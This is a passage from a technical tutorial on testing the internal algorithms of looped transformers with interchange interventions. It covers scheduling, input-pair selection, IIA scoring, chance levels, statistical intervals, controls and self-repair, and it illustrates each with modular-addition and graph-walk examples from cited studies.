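Even a fixed number of training iterations doesn't guarantee a steady pace. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained looped transformers on walks of one to eight hops, with a loss only on the final answer. They then asked for eight hops on 512 cycles of ten nodes, from every possible start, applied the output layer after every iteration, and recorded the most common prediction. The table lists how many nodes this prediction advanced at each iteration from the second on, in four of their training runs:

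| Iterations in training | Run | Nodes advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 7, 0, 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |

Five other runs with eight iterations advanced one node per iteration. So most of the variation is between training runs, but run 11 and the six-iteration run 6 each mix both speeds within one model. In run 0 the prediction stays near the start and then jumps to the answer, so the nodes in between can't be matched to iterations. These are the most common predictions over all test walks, and individual walks may progress differently.

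Wu and colleagues also showed that the same block can move either one node or two in an iteration. They froze a trained model and learned a linear change to the state entering one extra iteration. One such change made the block move one node further in 99.6 percent of cases, and another made it move two nodes in 98.2 percent. The number of nodes the block moves therefore depends on the state entering it as well as on its weights.

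The hypothesis can allow for an uneven pace through a count c(t), the number of task steps complete after iteration t. The total in the network's state should then satisfy

m(h(t)) = s(c(t)),

and iteration t + 1 should apply the addition c(t+1) − c(t) times. For the six-iteration run 6, the table implies counts of 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, provided that it ends on the correct node.

A constant delay is a simple case of such a count. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained three looped transformers of the same design on different tasks. In the model that followed relations between entities, the state after the third iteration gave the result of the third step. In the other two, one of which repeatedly multiplied numbers and one of which composed functions, that state gave the result of the second step. All three kept the result at the position where the answer comes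 out. Another of their designs moved the result along the input by one or two positions per iteration, so a schedule for it must specify positions as well as iterations.

If the pace also differs between inputs, the algorithm needs a variable for the number of digits added so far. Suppose that after the second iteration the base run has added two digits and the source run only one, and both totals are 8. Copying the total alone changes nothing, and the network still answers 3. If the swap also copies the count, the network continues as if it had added only one digit, adds 1 and 5 to the 8, and answers 4. An experimenter who ignored the difference in pace would have expected 2 in both cases.

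Massoli and colleagues avoid this problem by matching runs on progress. Their second set of models follows chains of up to 22 facts stored in the weights, and the entities along a chain again become readable in order. At each iteration, they find how far along the chain a probe reads every entity correctly and with high confidence. They take the most common such point in separate data, then use only pairs in which both runs have reached it. This keeps the two runs at the same task step but leaves out runs with an unusual pace.

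### Values that a network need not keep

The hypothesis so far rests on the assumption that a correct network needs every intermediate value, which is true for addition modulo 10 but not always for multiplication. In modular addition, different totals always lead to different answers if the remaining digits are the same, so the network must distinguish a 7 from an 8, however it encodes them. But if the only remaining step is to multiply by 5 and keep the last digit, every even number gives 0 and every odd number gives 5, so a network could discard everything except whether its current number is odd or even.

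In general, let G stand for all the remaining steps together. Two values u and v may be merged if

G(u) = G(v).

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, analysed this for a task in which each step multiplies the current value s by a given number x, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus M:

s → (x · s + 1) mod M.

They prove that a step keeps all values distinct exactly when x and M have no common factor. Otherwise, if the largest common factor is d, the step sends d different values to each result. When M is prime, no multiplier from 1 to M − 1 shares a factor with it, so nothing merges. When M is 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers do. Multiplying by 10, for example, turns 50 possible values into five. If 10 and then 5 are the last two multipliers, the result is

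5 · (10 · s + 1) + 1 = 50 · s + 6,

which leaves a remainder of 6 for every s. The network can answer correctly without having computed any of the earlier steps.

Liang and Pan tested this on CODI, a type of model that produces a fixed number of hidden vectors instead of written reasoning before it answers. With M = 50 and two or three steps, they could read the intermediate values from the hidden vectors. With four or more steps, they could reliably read only the last one or two values, even with 31 steps. With M = 41, a prime, they could no longer read even the late values, and accuracy dropped sharply. Both findings would make sense if the network computes only the end of a long chain, a shortcut that works for M = 50 but not for M = 41.

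Liang and colleagues applied the same idea to looped transformers and tested them on chains longer than those in training. One design re-injects the input and uses as many iterations as there are inputs. The other receives the input once and trains with a varying number of iterations. The table shows whether each design succeeded on the longer chains:

| Modulus | Prime? | Iterations matched to length | Iterations independent of length |
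|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | yes | yes | no |
| 19 | yes | no | no |
| 25 | no | yes | yes |
| 29 | yes | no | no |
| 30 | no | yes | yes |
| 35 | no | yes | yes |
| 40 | no | yes | yes |
| 50 | no | yes | no |

Composite moduli were clearly easier. Size doesn't explain the difference, since both designs succeeded with 25 and 30 but failed with the primes 19 and 29. Success doesn't require steps that merge values, though, because the first design also succeeded with the prime 11 and on tasks made entirely of steps that keep all values distinct.

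The intermediate values also differed. In the first design with M = 11, the logit lens recovered more than 95 percent of these values from the third iteration on. With M = 50, the model also answered correctly, but its earlier values were only weakly readable and became clear near the last steps. This is consistent with a shortcut but doesn't prove that the model used one, because the logit lens can miss values that are present.

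The hypothesis for such a task should replace the exact value with the group of values that the remaining steps treat alike. Suppose M is 50 and the only remaining multiplier is 10. The values 12 and 17 both lead to 21, whereas 13 leads to 31. Only the remainder after division by 5 matters, so the algorithm's variable needs five values instead of 50. A probe for those five groups may succeed where a probe for the exact value fails. Replacing 12 with 13 should change the answer to 31. Replacing 12 with 17 should leave it at 21 whether the network keeps the exact value or only the group, so this swap can't distinguish the two hypotheses. If the remaining multipliers are 10 and 5, all values belong to one group, and the algorithm no longer needs the variable at that step.

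The groups also depend on what the network has already read. A looped transformer has the whole input from the start, so it can merge values according to the multipliers still to come. A GRU that reads one multiplier at a time can merge two values only if they lead to the same answer whatever multipliers follow. Since the next multipliers could all be 1, it has to keep all reachable values distinct. The exact value therefore remains the right variable for a GRU, while the groups in a looped transformer may change from one input to the next.

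## Choosing input pairs and scoring the swaps

Once the schedule shows when each total should appear, the experimenter can choose pairs of inputs, swap the states and count how often the network gives the predicted answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it as

IIA = (1/N) · Σ 1[y(i) = y*(i)],

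where N is the number of swaps, y(i) is the network's answer after swap i, and y*(i) is the counterfactual prediction. The bracket counts as 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. In the full definition, the sum covers every ordered pair of inputs. The running example has 10,000 possible inputs and therefore 100 million ordered pairs, so in practice experimenters use a random sample.

### What a single swap can show

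Suppose we swap the total after the first task step. The source total of 8 replaces the base total of 7, which, as worked out earlier, should lead to 9 and then 4. Other answers suggest other explanations:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 4 | The network continued from the source total, as predicted |
| 3 | The swap had no effect |
| 8 | The swap carried over the whole source computation |
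| 6 | The network was one step behind, so the swap copied the start digit 6 |
| 2 | The network was one step ahead, so the swap copied the total 7 |
| Any other | The swap may have damaged the state |

Only the answer 4 counts towards IIA, but the wrong answers help explain a low score. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of language models that also process images, therefore counts predicted answers, original answers and the source run's own answers separately. None of its 384 main swaps gave the predicted answer, although some changed the output.

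The table can distinguish the outcomes only because each one gives a different answer for this pair. With the source 6, 2, 4, 2, the total after the first step is again 8, but the source run's own answer is now 4, the same as the prediction. A swap that carried over the whole source computation would then count as a success. If all digits are random, the base answer, the source answer and the prediction all differ in 72 percent of pairs, and the experimenter can discard the rest.

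Another option is to build the input pair from the desired output. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) does this for networks that memorize a sequence and repeat it. Each pair starts from a target sequence and a random choice of positions. The base is the target with random replacements at the chosen positions, and the source is the target with random replacements everywhere else. Copying the chosen positions from source to base should make the network output the target, which normally matches neither input.

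Yes-or-no questions have only two possible answers, so the three outcomes of a swap can't all produce different answers. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses different answer words in the two prompts, "true" and "false" in one and "cat" and "dog" in the other. A successful swap changes "dog" to "cat", whereas "true" or "false" would suggest that the swap had copied the other prompt's answer.

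A network's design can rule out some explanations for a successful swap. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers a table of rules for moving between states, followed by a list of input symbols. The two inputs in each pair differ only up to the position of the swap, so the predicted output after the swap is the source run's continuation. The swap can't produce this output by copying the source run's later answers, because each position can only use information from itself and earlier positions.

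### Chance levels

If the swaps never change a network's output, the network still scores a success whenever the predicted answer matches the base run's normal answer. With ten equally likely totals, the two runs have the same total in one pair out of ten, so the network scores about 10 percent. With a balanced yes-or-no answer, it scores about 50 percent.

The chance level also depends on the algorithm. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, asked the language model Alpaca whether a price lay between two bounds. They tested four algorithms by swapping learned parts of its state. Swapping randomly chosen parts scored about 50 percent for the two algorithms that check the bounds separately, but about 60 percent for the two that use the midpoint or the whole interval. The interval algorithm's best score of 72 percent is therefore less impressive than it looks. One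 way to make such scores comparable is

(IIA − chance) / (ceiling − chance).

Wu and colleagues coloured their charts using the model's task accuracy, 85 percent, as the maximum. On this scale, which starts at chance, the interval algorithm's score of 72 percent, against a chance level of 60, becomes (72 − 60) / (85 − 60), or 48 percent. The algorithm that checks both bounds scored 83 percent at one location, against a chance level of 53, which becomes 94 percent.

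A simpler solution is to drop pairs whose prediction equals the base run's normal answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call the remaining pairs impactful. A network whose answer never changes after a swap scores zero on these pairs. Zhou and colleagues kept 237 of 256 pairs under this rule.

The dropped pairs can still help check whether a swap copies only the total. The source 5, 2, 9, 1 has the same total as the base after the first step, so copying the total should leave the answer at 3. If the answer changes, the swap probably copied something besides the total. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) therefore test separately whether swaps change the answer when they should and leave the variable's effect unchanged when they should. They point out that mixing the two kinds of pairs can give a high score to a swap that does nothing.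 Even if both kinds have equal weight, such a swap averages 50 percent, because it scores 0 percent on pairs where the answer should change and 100 percent on the others.

Random changes to the input may produce too few useful pairs. Chang and colleagues tested a GRU that adds two four-bit binary numbers, treating the carried digits as the algorithm's variables. If both numbers are 0000, changing a single bit never produces a carry. So for each base input, they used eight sources that each change one bit and 18 chosen to change a particular carry.

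### What to compare, and when

The experimenter can check the next intermediate value, the final answer or everything in between. In the example, the network should hold 9 after the next task step and answer 4 at the end. Liang and colleagues read the next value immediately after the iteration with the swap. This tests a single step, but it only works if the value can be read from the network. Checking the final answer avoids that requirement, but a later error can make the answer wrong even if the swap succeeded, and a loop that converges can erase the swap's effect.

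Zhou and colleagues required the whole continuation to match, which meant 24 further positions for a swap at position 8. This standard is strict, because even if each step were right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 79 percent of continuations would be entirely correct. They also read each answer at the iteration when it first appears. In many of their models, early answers fade later, so reading them all at the last iteration would have counted the faded ones as failed swaps.

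Exact match ignores how close the network came. Suppose a swap raises the probability of 4 from 1 percent to 45 percent, but 3 remains slightly more likely. IIA counts this as a failure, the same as if nothing had happened. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *CAuSE* (2025) uses it as a training loss that compares two models' outputs after matching swaps. When the algorithm is certain of its answer, the divergence from the algorithm to the network is simply

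−log P(4),

where P(4) is the network's probability for 4. It falls from 4.6 to 0.8 in this example. Such a measure can reveal a partial effect, but it doesn't show how often the network would actually give the predicted answer, so it is best reported alongside IIA.

### Which inputs to include

If the network gets the source input wrong, its state may contain the wrong total, and a failed swap is then weak evidence about whether the network uses totals. When Chang and colleagues tested a language model, they therefore kept only pairs in which the model solved both inputs. Researchers who apply this restriction should state it, because their results don't cover the inputs the network gets wrong.

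Inputs that the model gets wrong can be informative. For the algorithm that checks both bounds, Wu and colleagues found a best IIA of 86 percent overall, 88 percent on inputs that Alpaca solved and 71 percent on inputs that it got wrong. The scores varied across layers and positions in much the same way for both groups, which suggests that Alpaca often uses the same intermediate values even when its final answer is wrong.

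The pairs used to choose what to swap should not be reused for the final score. Chang and colleagues use one set of pairs to find candidate locations, a second to choose among them and a third for the final test. In the binary addition task, they split the 256 base inputs into groups of 128, 64 and 64, so no base input appears in more than one set.

Testing on new pairs matters even if the experimenter copies whole states and has nothing to train. Suppose someone tries 30 locations with 60 pairs each, and the true score is 50 percent everywhere. If the results are independent, the best location will typically score about 63 percent by luck. Scoring that location again on new pairs removes this advantage.

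### How certain a score is

With about 60 pairs, even a perfect score leaves some doubt. A standard way to express this is the 95 percent Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n the number of pairs and z = 1.96. Liang and colleagues sampled 64 walks through a network of facts. In one test, 58 of 58 usable swaps succeeded within the trained range, and 54 of 59 did so beyond it. The intervals are about 94 to 100 percent and 82 to 96 percent. If the two samples were independent, an exact test would give a difference this large about 6 percent of the time by luck. The unaltered model was also slightly worse beyond the trained range, at 60 of 64, so the swap need not explain the drop.

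Even when no swap succeeds, the true success rate may be above zero. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* reports an interval from 0 to 0 for its 384 failed swaps, which is too narrow. An exact interval for independent swaps would extend from 0 to almost 1 percent.

Related pairs increase the true uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues, for example, note that their 512 test inputs for each model and length come from only 16 rule tables, with 32 inputs each. If one table is unusually easy, all its inputs may succeed. A cautious analysis would treat the table as the unit of sampling, for example by repeatedly resampling whole tables. Training several networks also tests whether the result depends on one training run.

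### Negative controls

The simplest control copies a state back into its own run. Any resulting change points to an error in the code. Geiger and colleagues note that IIA equals ordinary accuracy when each input is its own source.

A second source can show whether the effect depends on the copied value. In the example, a source with a total of 5 after the first step should make the network answer 1. If the network answers 4 again, the first source's total of 8 can't have caused that answer. For this reason, *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* gives each control its own predicted answer. It also compares the probability of the main swap's answer under the main swap and under the control.

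A swap or change along particular directions should be compared with one of equal size along random directions. Liang and colleagues added a vector meant to make an already used input selectable again. Accuracy rose from 9.4 to 93.8 percent, whereas a random vector of the same length left it at 9.4 percent. The size of the disturbance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

Running the search on an untrained network tests the search method as well as the swap. Wu and colleagues searched for the price algorithm in a language model with random weights, which had almost no ability to do the task. The best result was 69 percent IIA, slightly above the 66 percent from always giving the most common answer. IIA fell to zero when they changed the prompts or used another set of random weights. The search could push the model towards "yes" or "no", and also towards "dog" and "give", but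 it had not found a way to distinguish between "yes" and "no".

### A network trained to pass

Low scores also need a control, because they may result from choosing the wrong location or from a mistake in the code. Interchange intervention training provides a network that should pass the test. For each training pair, it makes the matching swap in the algorithm and the network, treats the algorithm's prediction as the correct answer, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Geiger, Wu and colleagues prove that if this error reaches zero, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

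Their smallest example is a network that answers yes only if two inputs, a and b, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

u = 0.45a + 0.05b and v = 0.05a + 0.5b,

and answers yes if u + v is greater than 1. The hypothesis is that u stands for a and v stands for b. The network answers all four inputs correctly, but each value also contains a little of the other input. If both inputs are true, these small contributions raise the sum from 0.95 to 1.05.

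One swap that fails uses a base run with a = 0 and b = 1 and a source run with a = 1 and b = 0. Copying u into the base run should produce a yes, because the altered run has a true value for each input. But u is 0.45 and v is 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the network outputs no. Across all pairs and both variables, 26 of 32 swaps succeed, which gives an IIA of 81.25 percent.

A network that ignored every swap would still score 75 percent, because 24 of the 32 swaps shouldn't change the answer. On the eight that should, the network is right only four times. After one training update, the same swap gives a weighted sum of 1.08, above the threshold of 0.95. All 32 swaps now succeed, and the answers to the four ordinary inputs stay the same.

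Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested larger networks. In one task, the network sees four handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the other three it should report. The test used combinations of digits that were missing from training:

| Training | Correct answers on new combinations | IIA on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| With interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |

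The high IIA shows that this type of network can carry out the algorithm at the chosen location, and that the test can detect it. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the same algorithm. In another task, on logical relations between sentences, a network trained on extra examples answered perfectly but had a very low IIA. A hypothesis can therefore be wrong even when the network answers correctly and the test works.

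### What a high average hides

When IIA is 80 percent, the failures could be scattered at random or concentrated in a group of inputs for which the algorithm is wrong. To check for such a group, Geiger, Lu and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each input and connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then look for the largest set of inputs that are all connected to each other, because the algorithm correctly predicts every swap within that set.

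*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses similar graphs to diagnose imperfect scores. One of its networks answers yes if conditions A and B are both true, or if C is true. At an early location, treating the state as the final answer gave an IIA of about 78 percent. The graph showed two groups of inputs, divided by whether A and B were both true. Swaps usually worked within either group but often failed between them.

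These failures occur because this location contains only C. A swap then fails if C is false in the source run and exactly one of the two runs has both A and B true. A, B and C are each true half the time, so swaps should fail in 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19 percent, of cases. This gives an expected IIA of 81 percent, close to the observed 78 percent. The failures thus indicate which variable to add to the algorithm.

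In recurrent networks, swaps may also fail mostly at late steps. In one of Liang and colleagues' looped transformers, a swap at position 5 produced the predicted next value in 90.6 percent of cases, but a swap at position 12, beyond the trained range, did so in only 56 percent. The average, about 73 percent, is far from both. Similarly, if swaps always succeed at the first 18 of 24 steps but only 40 percent of the time at the last six, the overall IIA is still 85 percent when each step has the same number of test pairs, and higher when more of the pairs use early steps. The experimenter should therefore report IIA and the number of pairs separately for each step.

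## Swapping hidden states between inputs

Once the experimenter has a schedule, a set of input pairs and a scoring rule, they can carry out the swap. In a looped transformer, they choose an iteration, one or more positions, and a site within the block, such as the input of its first layer or the output of a later one. As in the basic procedure, they then save the source run's state there, write it into the base run, let the computation finish and compare the result with the counterfactual prediction.

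In networks with re-injection, the effect of a swap depends on where it is made. If the network adds the embedded input to the state before the first layer, a swap after this addition also copies the source's input at that position. In the running example, a swap at the position of the base run's 1 would then bring in the source's 9 along with its total of 7. If the swap comes before the addition, the network adds the base run's own digit to the swapped state.

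The experimenter can also repeat the overwriting at every later iteration, as with the settling loops described earlier. This only makes sense if the value is supposed to stay at the same position. In a network that keeps its running total at a single position, repeated overwriting would erase every later total.

### Swapping the entity but not the relation

The clearest success comes from Liang and colleagues, whose looped transformers walk through a graph of entities. The prompt gives a start entity and a list of relations, and the network must name the entity at the end. Each relation maps every entity to exactly one other, and no two entities to the same one. Training covered walks of up to 11 relations.

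The first of their two designs re-injects the input and applies about one relation per iteration. It keeps the current entity at the last position of the prompt, where it also gives its answer. At the start of an iteration, Liang and colleagues replaced the state at this position with the state from another walk at the same iteration and left the states of the relations unchanged. Suppose the base walk has reached Anna and her employer comes next, while the source walk has reached Ben and his birthplace comes next. If the copied state holds the current entity, the network should name Ben's employer.

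After the swap, the network named the predicted entity in 100 percent of cases at hop 5, 93.8 percent at hop 11 and 95.2 percent at hop 14, which is three hops beyond the trained range. It never named the entity that would normally come next in the base run. The attention head that tracks the walk still pointed to the base run's next relation, so the swap changed the entity without changing the choice of relation. The unaltered network gets hop 14 right in 93.8 percent of cases, so the network handled an entity from another run about as well as its own.

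A second model, trained on a different graph, gave 90.3 percent at hop 11 and 93.7 percent at hop 14. Liang and colleagues didn't run this test on their arithmetic and function-composition tasks, so the result covers only graph walks. Because they read the entity right after the iteration with the swap, the percentages apply to single hops, not whole walks.

### Why the remaining steps should differ

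Ben's employer is a convincing answer because neither run would have produced it alone. But if the two runs have the same remaining steps, the prediction always equals the source's own answer. In the running example, this would happen with the source 6, 2, 9, 5, whose total after two steps is 7 and whose answer is 2. We then can't tell from an answer of 2 whether the network added the base run's 5 to the copied total or carried over the source's answer. To test the step, the two runs need different remaining steps, so that the network can reach the predicted answer only by applying the base run's step to the source run's value. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* uses such a pair. The base run has the value 2 and must add 3, while the source run has the value 12 and ends at 11. The prediction is 12 + 3 = 15, whereas a copied answer would be 11.

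Sesodia and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their chain-following models, with very different results. They copied the state just before the answer and at the answer's first digit. They needed the second position because some nodes have two-digit names. When they copied only the first position, the second digit changed to the source's in fewer than a tenth of cases.

In the first test, both prompts listed the same links but started from different nodes. The models had eight iterations for six hops. The five training runs gave the following results:

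| Training run | How often the model gave the source's answer |
|---|---|
| 43 and 44 | Always, if the swap came after iteration 2 or later |
| 45 | 97 percent after iteration 2, at least 99.8 percent later |
| 42 | Always, but only from iteration 6 on |
| 46 | 46 to 70 percent (this model answers only 76 percent of unaltered questions correctly) |

An untrained model gave neither run's answer. The trained models clearly rely on the copied states. A swap as early as iteration 2 probably copies an unfinished walk, since the probes usually found the answer only in later iterations. But both prompts had the same links, so the result can't show whether the model looked up the remaining hops in the base prompt or the copied state already contained the information needed to finish the walk.

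In the second test, the prompts had the same start node but different links. Suppose the source walk has reached node 8 after two hops, and the base prompt contains the links 8 → 4 and 4 → 13. With two hops left, a model that applies the base run's links to the source's node should answer 13. Only one of the five training runs gave these composed answers more often than chance, peaking at 19 percent against a chance level of about 6 percent. The other four stayed at or below 6 percent, as did every run of the design with sixteen iterations.

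These failures weaken the case for a reusable hop, but they don't refute it. The prediction seems to assume one hop per iteration, because it becomes identical to the source's answer from iteration 6 on. Since these models often need two iterations for the first hop, some predictions may be one hop off. Computing the answers for a walk one hop ahead and one hop behind would test this. The copied state may also depend on the prompt it came from. For instance, it could record the next link's position in the list, which would be useless with a different list. Then the model might still follow the chain step by step, but a node's number alone would be the wrong variable for the algorithm.

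### States that move along the input

A source with the same remaining steps can still be informative if the swapped position comes before them in the prompt. For example, the second design of Liang and colleagues receives the input once and stores the entities along the prompt, so the entity reached after the fifth relation is stored at that relation's position. Since no position receives information from later ones, the source's state at position 5 can't contain the result of the sixth relation. If that result appears at position 6 after the swap, the network must have computed it there.

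In this experiment, the source had the same relations as the base but a different start entity, so the two walks differed at every hop. Liang and colleagues used walks of 14 relations and repeated the overwriting until the last iteration. These are the results for 64 walks:

| | Swap at position 5 | Swap at position 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First affected position | 6 | 13 |
| Source's entity ranked first there | 90.6% | 56.3% |
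| Average probability of the source's entity there | 0.582 | 0.320 |
| Probability of the base's entity, before and after | 0.720 → 0.058 | 0.745 → 0.038 |

The swap at position 5 also affected the network's answer at the end of the walk. The network gave the source's final answer in 73.4 percent of cases and the original one in 12.5 percent. Without the swap, its accuracy was 85.9 percent. In two further models trained on other graphs, the same swap produced the source's final answer in only 51.6 and 50.0 percent of cases.

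These results could also arise if the copied state contained the source's start entity and the network retraced the walk from there, since the relations are the same. Liang and colleagues tested this with a source that reaches the same entity by a different route, a control similar to the sources with equal totals described earlier. At position 12, this swap lowered the probability of the correct next entity from 0.745 to 0.344. This is still far above the 0.038 that remains after a swap with a different entity, so the entity matters, but something else in the state matters too. The control also helps explain the weak result at position 12. A foreign state with the right entity leads to the right next entity with a probability of 0.344, and a foreign state with another entity leads to that entity's successor with a probability of 0.320, so most of the loss seems to come from inserting a foreign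 state at all.

Massoli and colleagues found almost no such loss in a released model from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* by Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026). This model stores the facts of its graph in its weights and receives only a start entity and a list of relations. Massoli and colleagues tested it on walks of ten hops with six iterations. As described earlier, they matched the two runs by progress, and they overwrote the state at the position of the latest entity that probes could read. Sources that reached the same entity by another route left the answer unchanged in 98.3 to 99.5 percent of cases. Sources with a different entity had the following effect:

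| Swap at the start of iteration | Hops already readable | Source's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 96.2% |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 84.3% |
| 5 | 8 | 92.4% |

Matching states by progress may explain part of the difference from the results of Liang and colleagues, who paired states from the same iteration and kept overwriting them. The models, tasks and measures also differ, so the comparison can't show whether it does. A swap at the start of iteration 1 gave the source's answer in 98.6 percent of cases, but this isn't evidence about the algorithm, because no hop is complete at that point and the swap only replaces the start entity in the input.

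The same experiments show how many later entities a swap affects within one iteration. Massoli and colleagues swapped only the part of the state that identifies the entity, in iterations 2 to 4. After one more iteration, probes found the source's next two entities in 81 to 98 percent of cases and the third in 31 to 71 percent. The swap hardly affected the fourth. One iteration can therefore carry out two or three hops, which agrees with the readings from ordinary runs in the table.

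### Moving an early entity to a later step

When the source input has the same relations as the input receiving the copied state, the swap can't test whether the network would apply a different relation to the copied entity. Liang and colleagues tested this in their second design by copying the state that represents the second entity of a walk to a later position in the same prompt, F, when the walk reached it. If the network uses the same rule at every position, position F + 1 should show the result of applying the relation at F + 1 to the second entity.

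The table gives the average probability of this result, at the iteration where it was highest:

| Position F | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted entity | 0.650 | 0.614 | 0.551 | 0.336 | 0.111 | 0.057 |

At position 12, the network applied a relation from beyond the trained range to an entity from near the start of the walk. It was not repeating the original continuation, since the entity that originally came third reached a probability of only 0.037. This is good evidence for a reusable step, although the effect weakens quickly after position 11. The effect also depends on when the copied state was saved, as a copy of the same entity from five iterations later hardly worked at any position.

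### Restoring a failed computation

A swap can also replace a bad state with a good one. Liang and colleagues' first design works well on prompts with 19 relations but fails on prompts with 29, even at hops that both lengths share. To locate the problem, they paired long prompts with short ones that had the same start entity and first 19 relations. The states at the shared relations are identical because no position has access to later ones. Only the last position, which holds the current entity, has access to the ten additional relations.

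In the long prompts, the network found the correct entity in 5.5 percent of cases over hops 12 to 19. When Liang and colleagues copied the last position's state from the short run into the long one just before each hop, accuracy rose to 83.6 percent, almost the same as the 84.0 percent in the short prompts. The network could still use the relations in the long prompt, so the failure at these hops came from the state at the last position.

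Kohli and colleagues used restoration to compare looped and ordinary transformers on two-hop questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" They changed the first entity and relation, which spoils the answer, then restored the original state at the position of the first relation, one layer at a time. In the looped model, restoring any layer of the first iteration helped recover the answer, even for facts that training had never combined. For such facts, the ordinary transformer retrieved the performer only from the seventh of its eight layers, which left too few layers to look up the spouse. The looped model can reuse the same stored facts in its next iteration.

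These restorations show that information about the first hop passes through this position. They don't show in what form, because a restored early layer may still contain the question about the performer instead of the answer, John Lennon. The logit lens readings help by showing when the performer becomes readable.

### Damage maps

To make a damage map, the experimenter replaces the hidden state at each position and iteration, one at a time, and records how much the output changes. The map can show where the network is sensitive before the experimenter has a hypothesis about the algorithm.

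Zhang and colleagues made such maps for their group-problem models, which output a running result at every position. After replacing the state at one position, they let the remaining iterations run and counted the wrong outputs. In all 72 combinations of position and iteration they tried, the replacement caused errors only at later positions. This probably follows from the design. The models have no position markers, so they can distinguish the order of the inputs only if each position receives information from just the earlier ones.

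The swap caused errors at later positions that did not yet have their final result, but did not affect those that did. The boundary between affected and unaffected positions moved along the input at the same speed as the correct outputs in ordinary runs. For example, if a model advances one position per iteration, changing the second total after two iterations makes the third wrong, but changing it after three iterations has no effect on the third. This confirms that the schedule from ordinary runs describes when the network uses its totals as well as when they become readable.

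Zhang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of individual parts of the block. Almost all damage to other positions passed through the first layer's attention. The second layer's attention had about a tenth of the effect, so swapping only its output would have missed most of the communication between positions.

Kohli and colleagues used a similar map to investigate why some of their early models, trained on up to 40 hops, seemed to solve walks of 80 hops. They took one question with 60 hops and replaced its states, one position and layer at a time, with those of a random question of the same length. The replacements mattered mainly near the end of the list of relations. Kohli and colleagues concluded that the model guessed the answer from the last few relations instead of following the walk.

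The map doesn't prove this conclusion, though it is plausible. In that first dataset, several entities could lead to the same next entity, and the last few relations almost determined the answer. Even a model that followed every hop would end at the same entity after most early changes, just as many values led to the same result in the multiplication task described earlier. Kohli and colleagues rebuilt the graph so that each relation sends different entities to different places, which means any change to an early entity must change the correct answer. The swap should therefore change the output of a model that follows every hop, but not the output of one that uses only the last few relations.

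### Networks that repair a swap

Some networks undo the swap. Zhang and colleagues changed stored results at positions the computation had already passed, then checked whether those positions were still wrong at the end. In three of four models, the error persisted in 95 to 99 percent of cases. In the fourth, trained on the group with 60 elements, it persisted in only 2 percent, because the model corrected the stored result within about one iteration.

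They then copied a stretch of finished results from one input into a run on another. The model for the 24 rearrangements kept 97 to 100 percent of the copied results. The self-repairing model kept 2 percent and returned to the base run's results in 99 percent of cases. Since the swap had replaced all the states in that stretch, the model must have recovered the original results from inputs it received again, presumably through re-injection.

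Such repair can produce a false negative. Suppose a looped transformer writes each total at the position of the digit it has added, and we replace the 8 at the position of the 1 with a 7. A self-repairing network may recompute 8 from the digits 3, 4 and 1 before the last position uses the 7. It then outputs 3, as it would if it never used the total.

Reading the swapped position again after the next iteration helps to distinguish the two cases. So does repeating the swap at every iteration, so that the network can't restore the old total:

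| What the network does | Total at the swapped position one iteration later | Answer after one swap | Answer after repeated swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the total | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Repairs the total, then uses it | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Used the total before the swap | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Never uses the total | 7 | 3 | 3 |

If the total returns to 8 but the answer remains 3 even after repeated swaps, the network probably computes its answer directly from the digits. In that case, the network does restore the total after a swap, but the original conclusion that it doesn't use the total was right.

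The last two rows look the same, and repeated swaps can't separate them. In the third row, the last position has already computed its answer and doesn't read the total again, which an earlier swap would reveal. Zhou and colleagues designed another way to separate such cases in models that process a list of symbols. After iteration 20, they swapped the state at position 16 and reset position 17 to a state it had earlier in the same run. They tested the swap and the reset separately and together. The reset brings in nothing from the source run, so it can't supply the predicted answer. If the answer follows the source only when they do both, position 17 had used the old value before the swap and can still use a new one.

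## Swapping hidden states between iterations

Most of the swaps so far copied a state from one input to another at the same iteration. The replacement can also come from a different iteration of the same run. This tests whether the network reuses the same operation on the same kind of state, and whether the state records progress, meaning which step comes next. Suppose a network encodes the total one way after the first iteration and another way after the second. Swaps between inputs could succeed at both iterations because each swap stays within one encoding. But if we copied the second total into the first iteration, the network could not continue from it.

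In the running example, the base total is 7 after the first step and 8 after the second. Suppose a looped transformer does one addition per iteration. We save the 8, run the same input again, put the 8 in place of the 7, and read the total after the next iteration:

| What the copied state contains | Total after the next iteration | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the total | 8 + 1 = 9 | 4 |
| The total and which digit is next | 8 + 5, so 3 | 3 |
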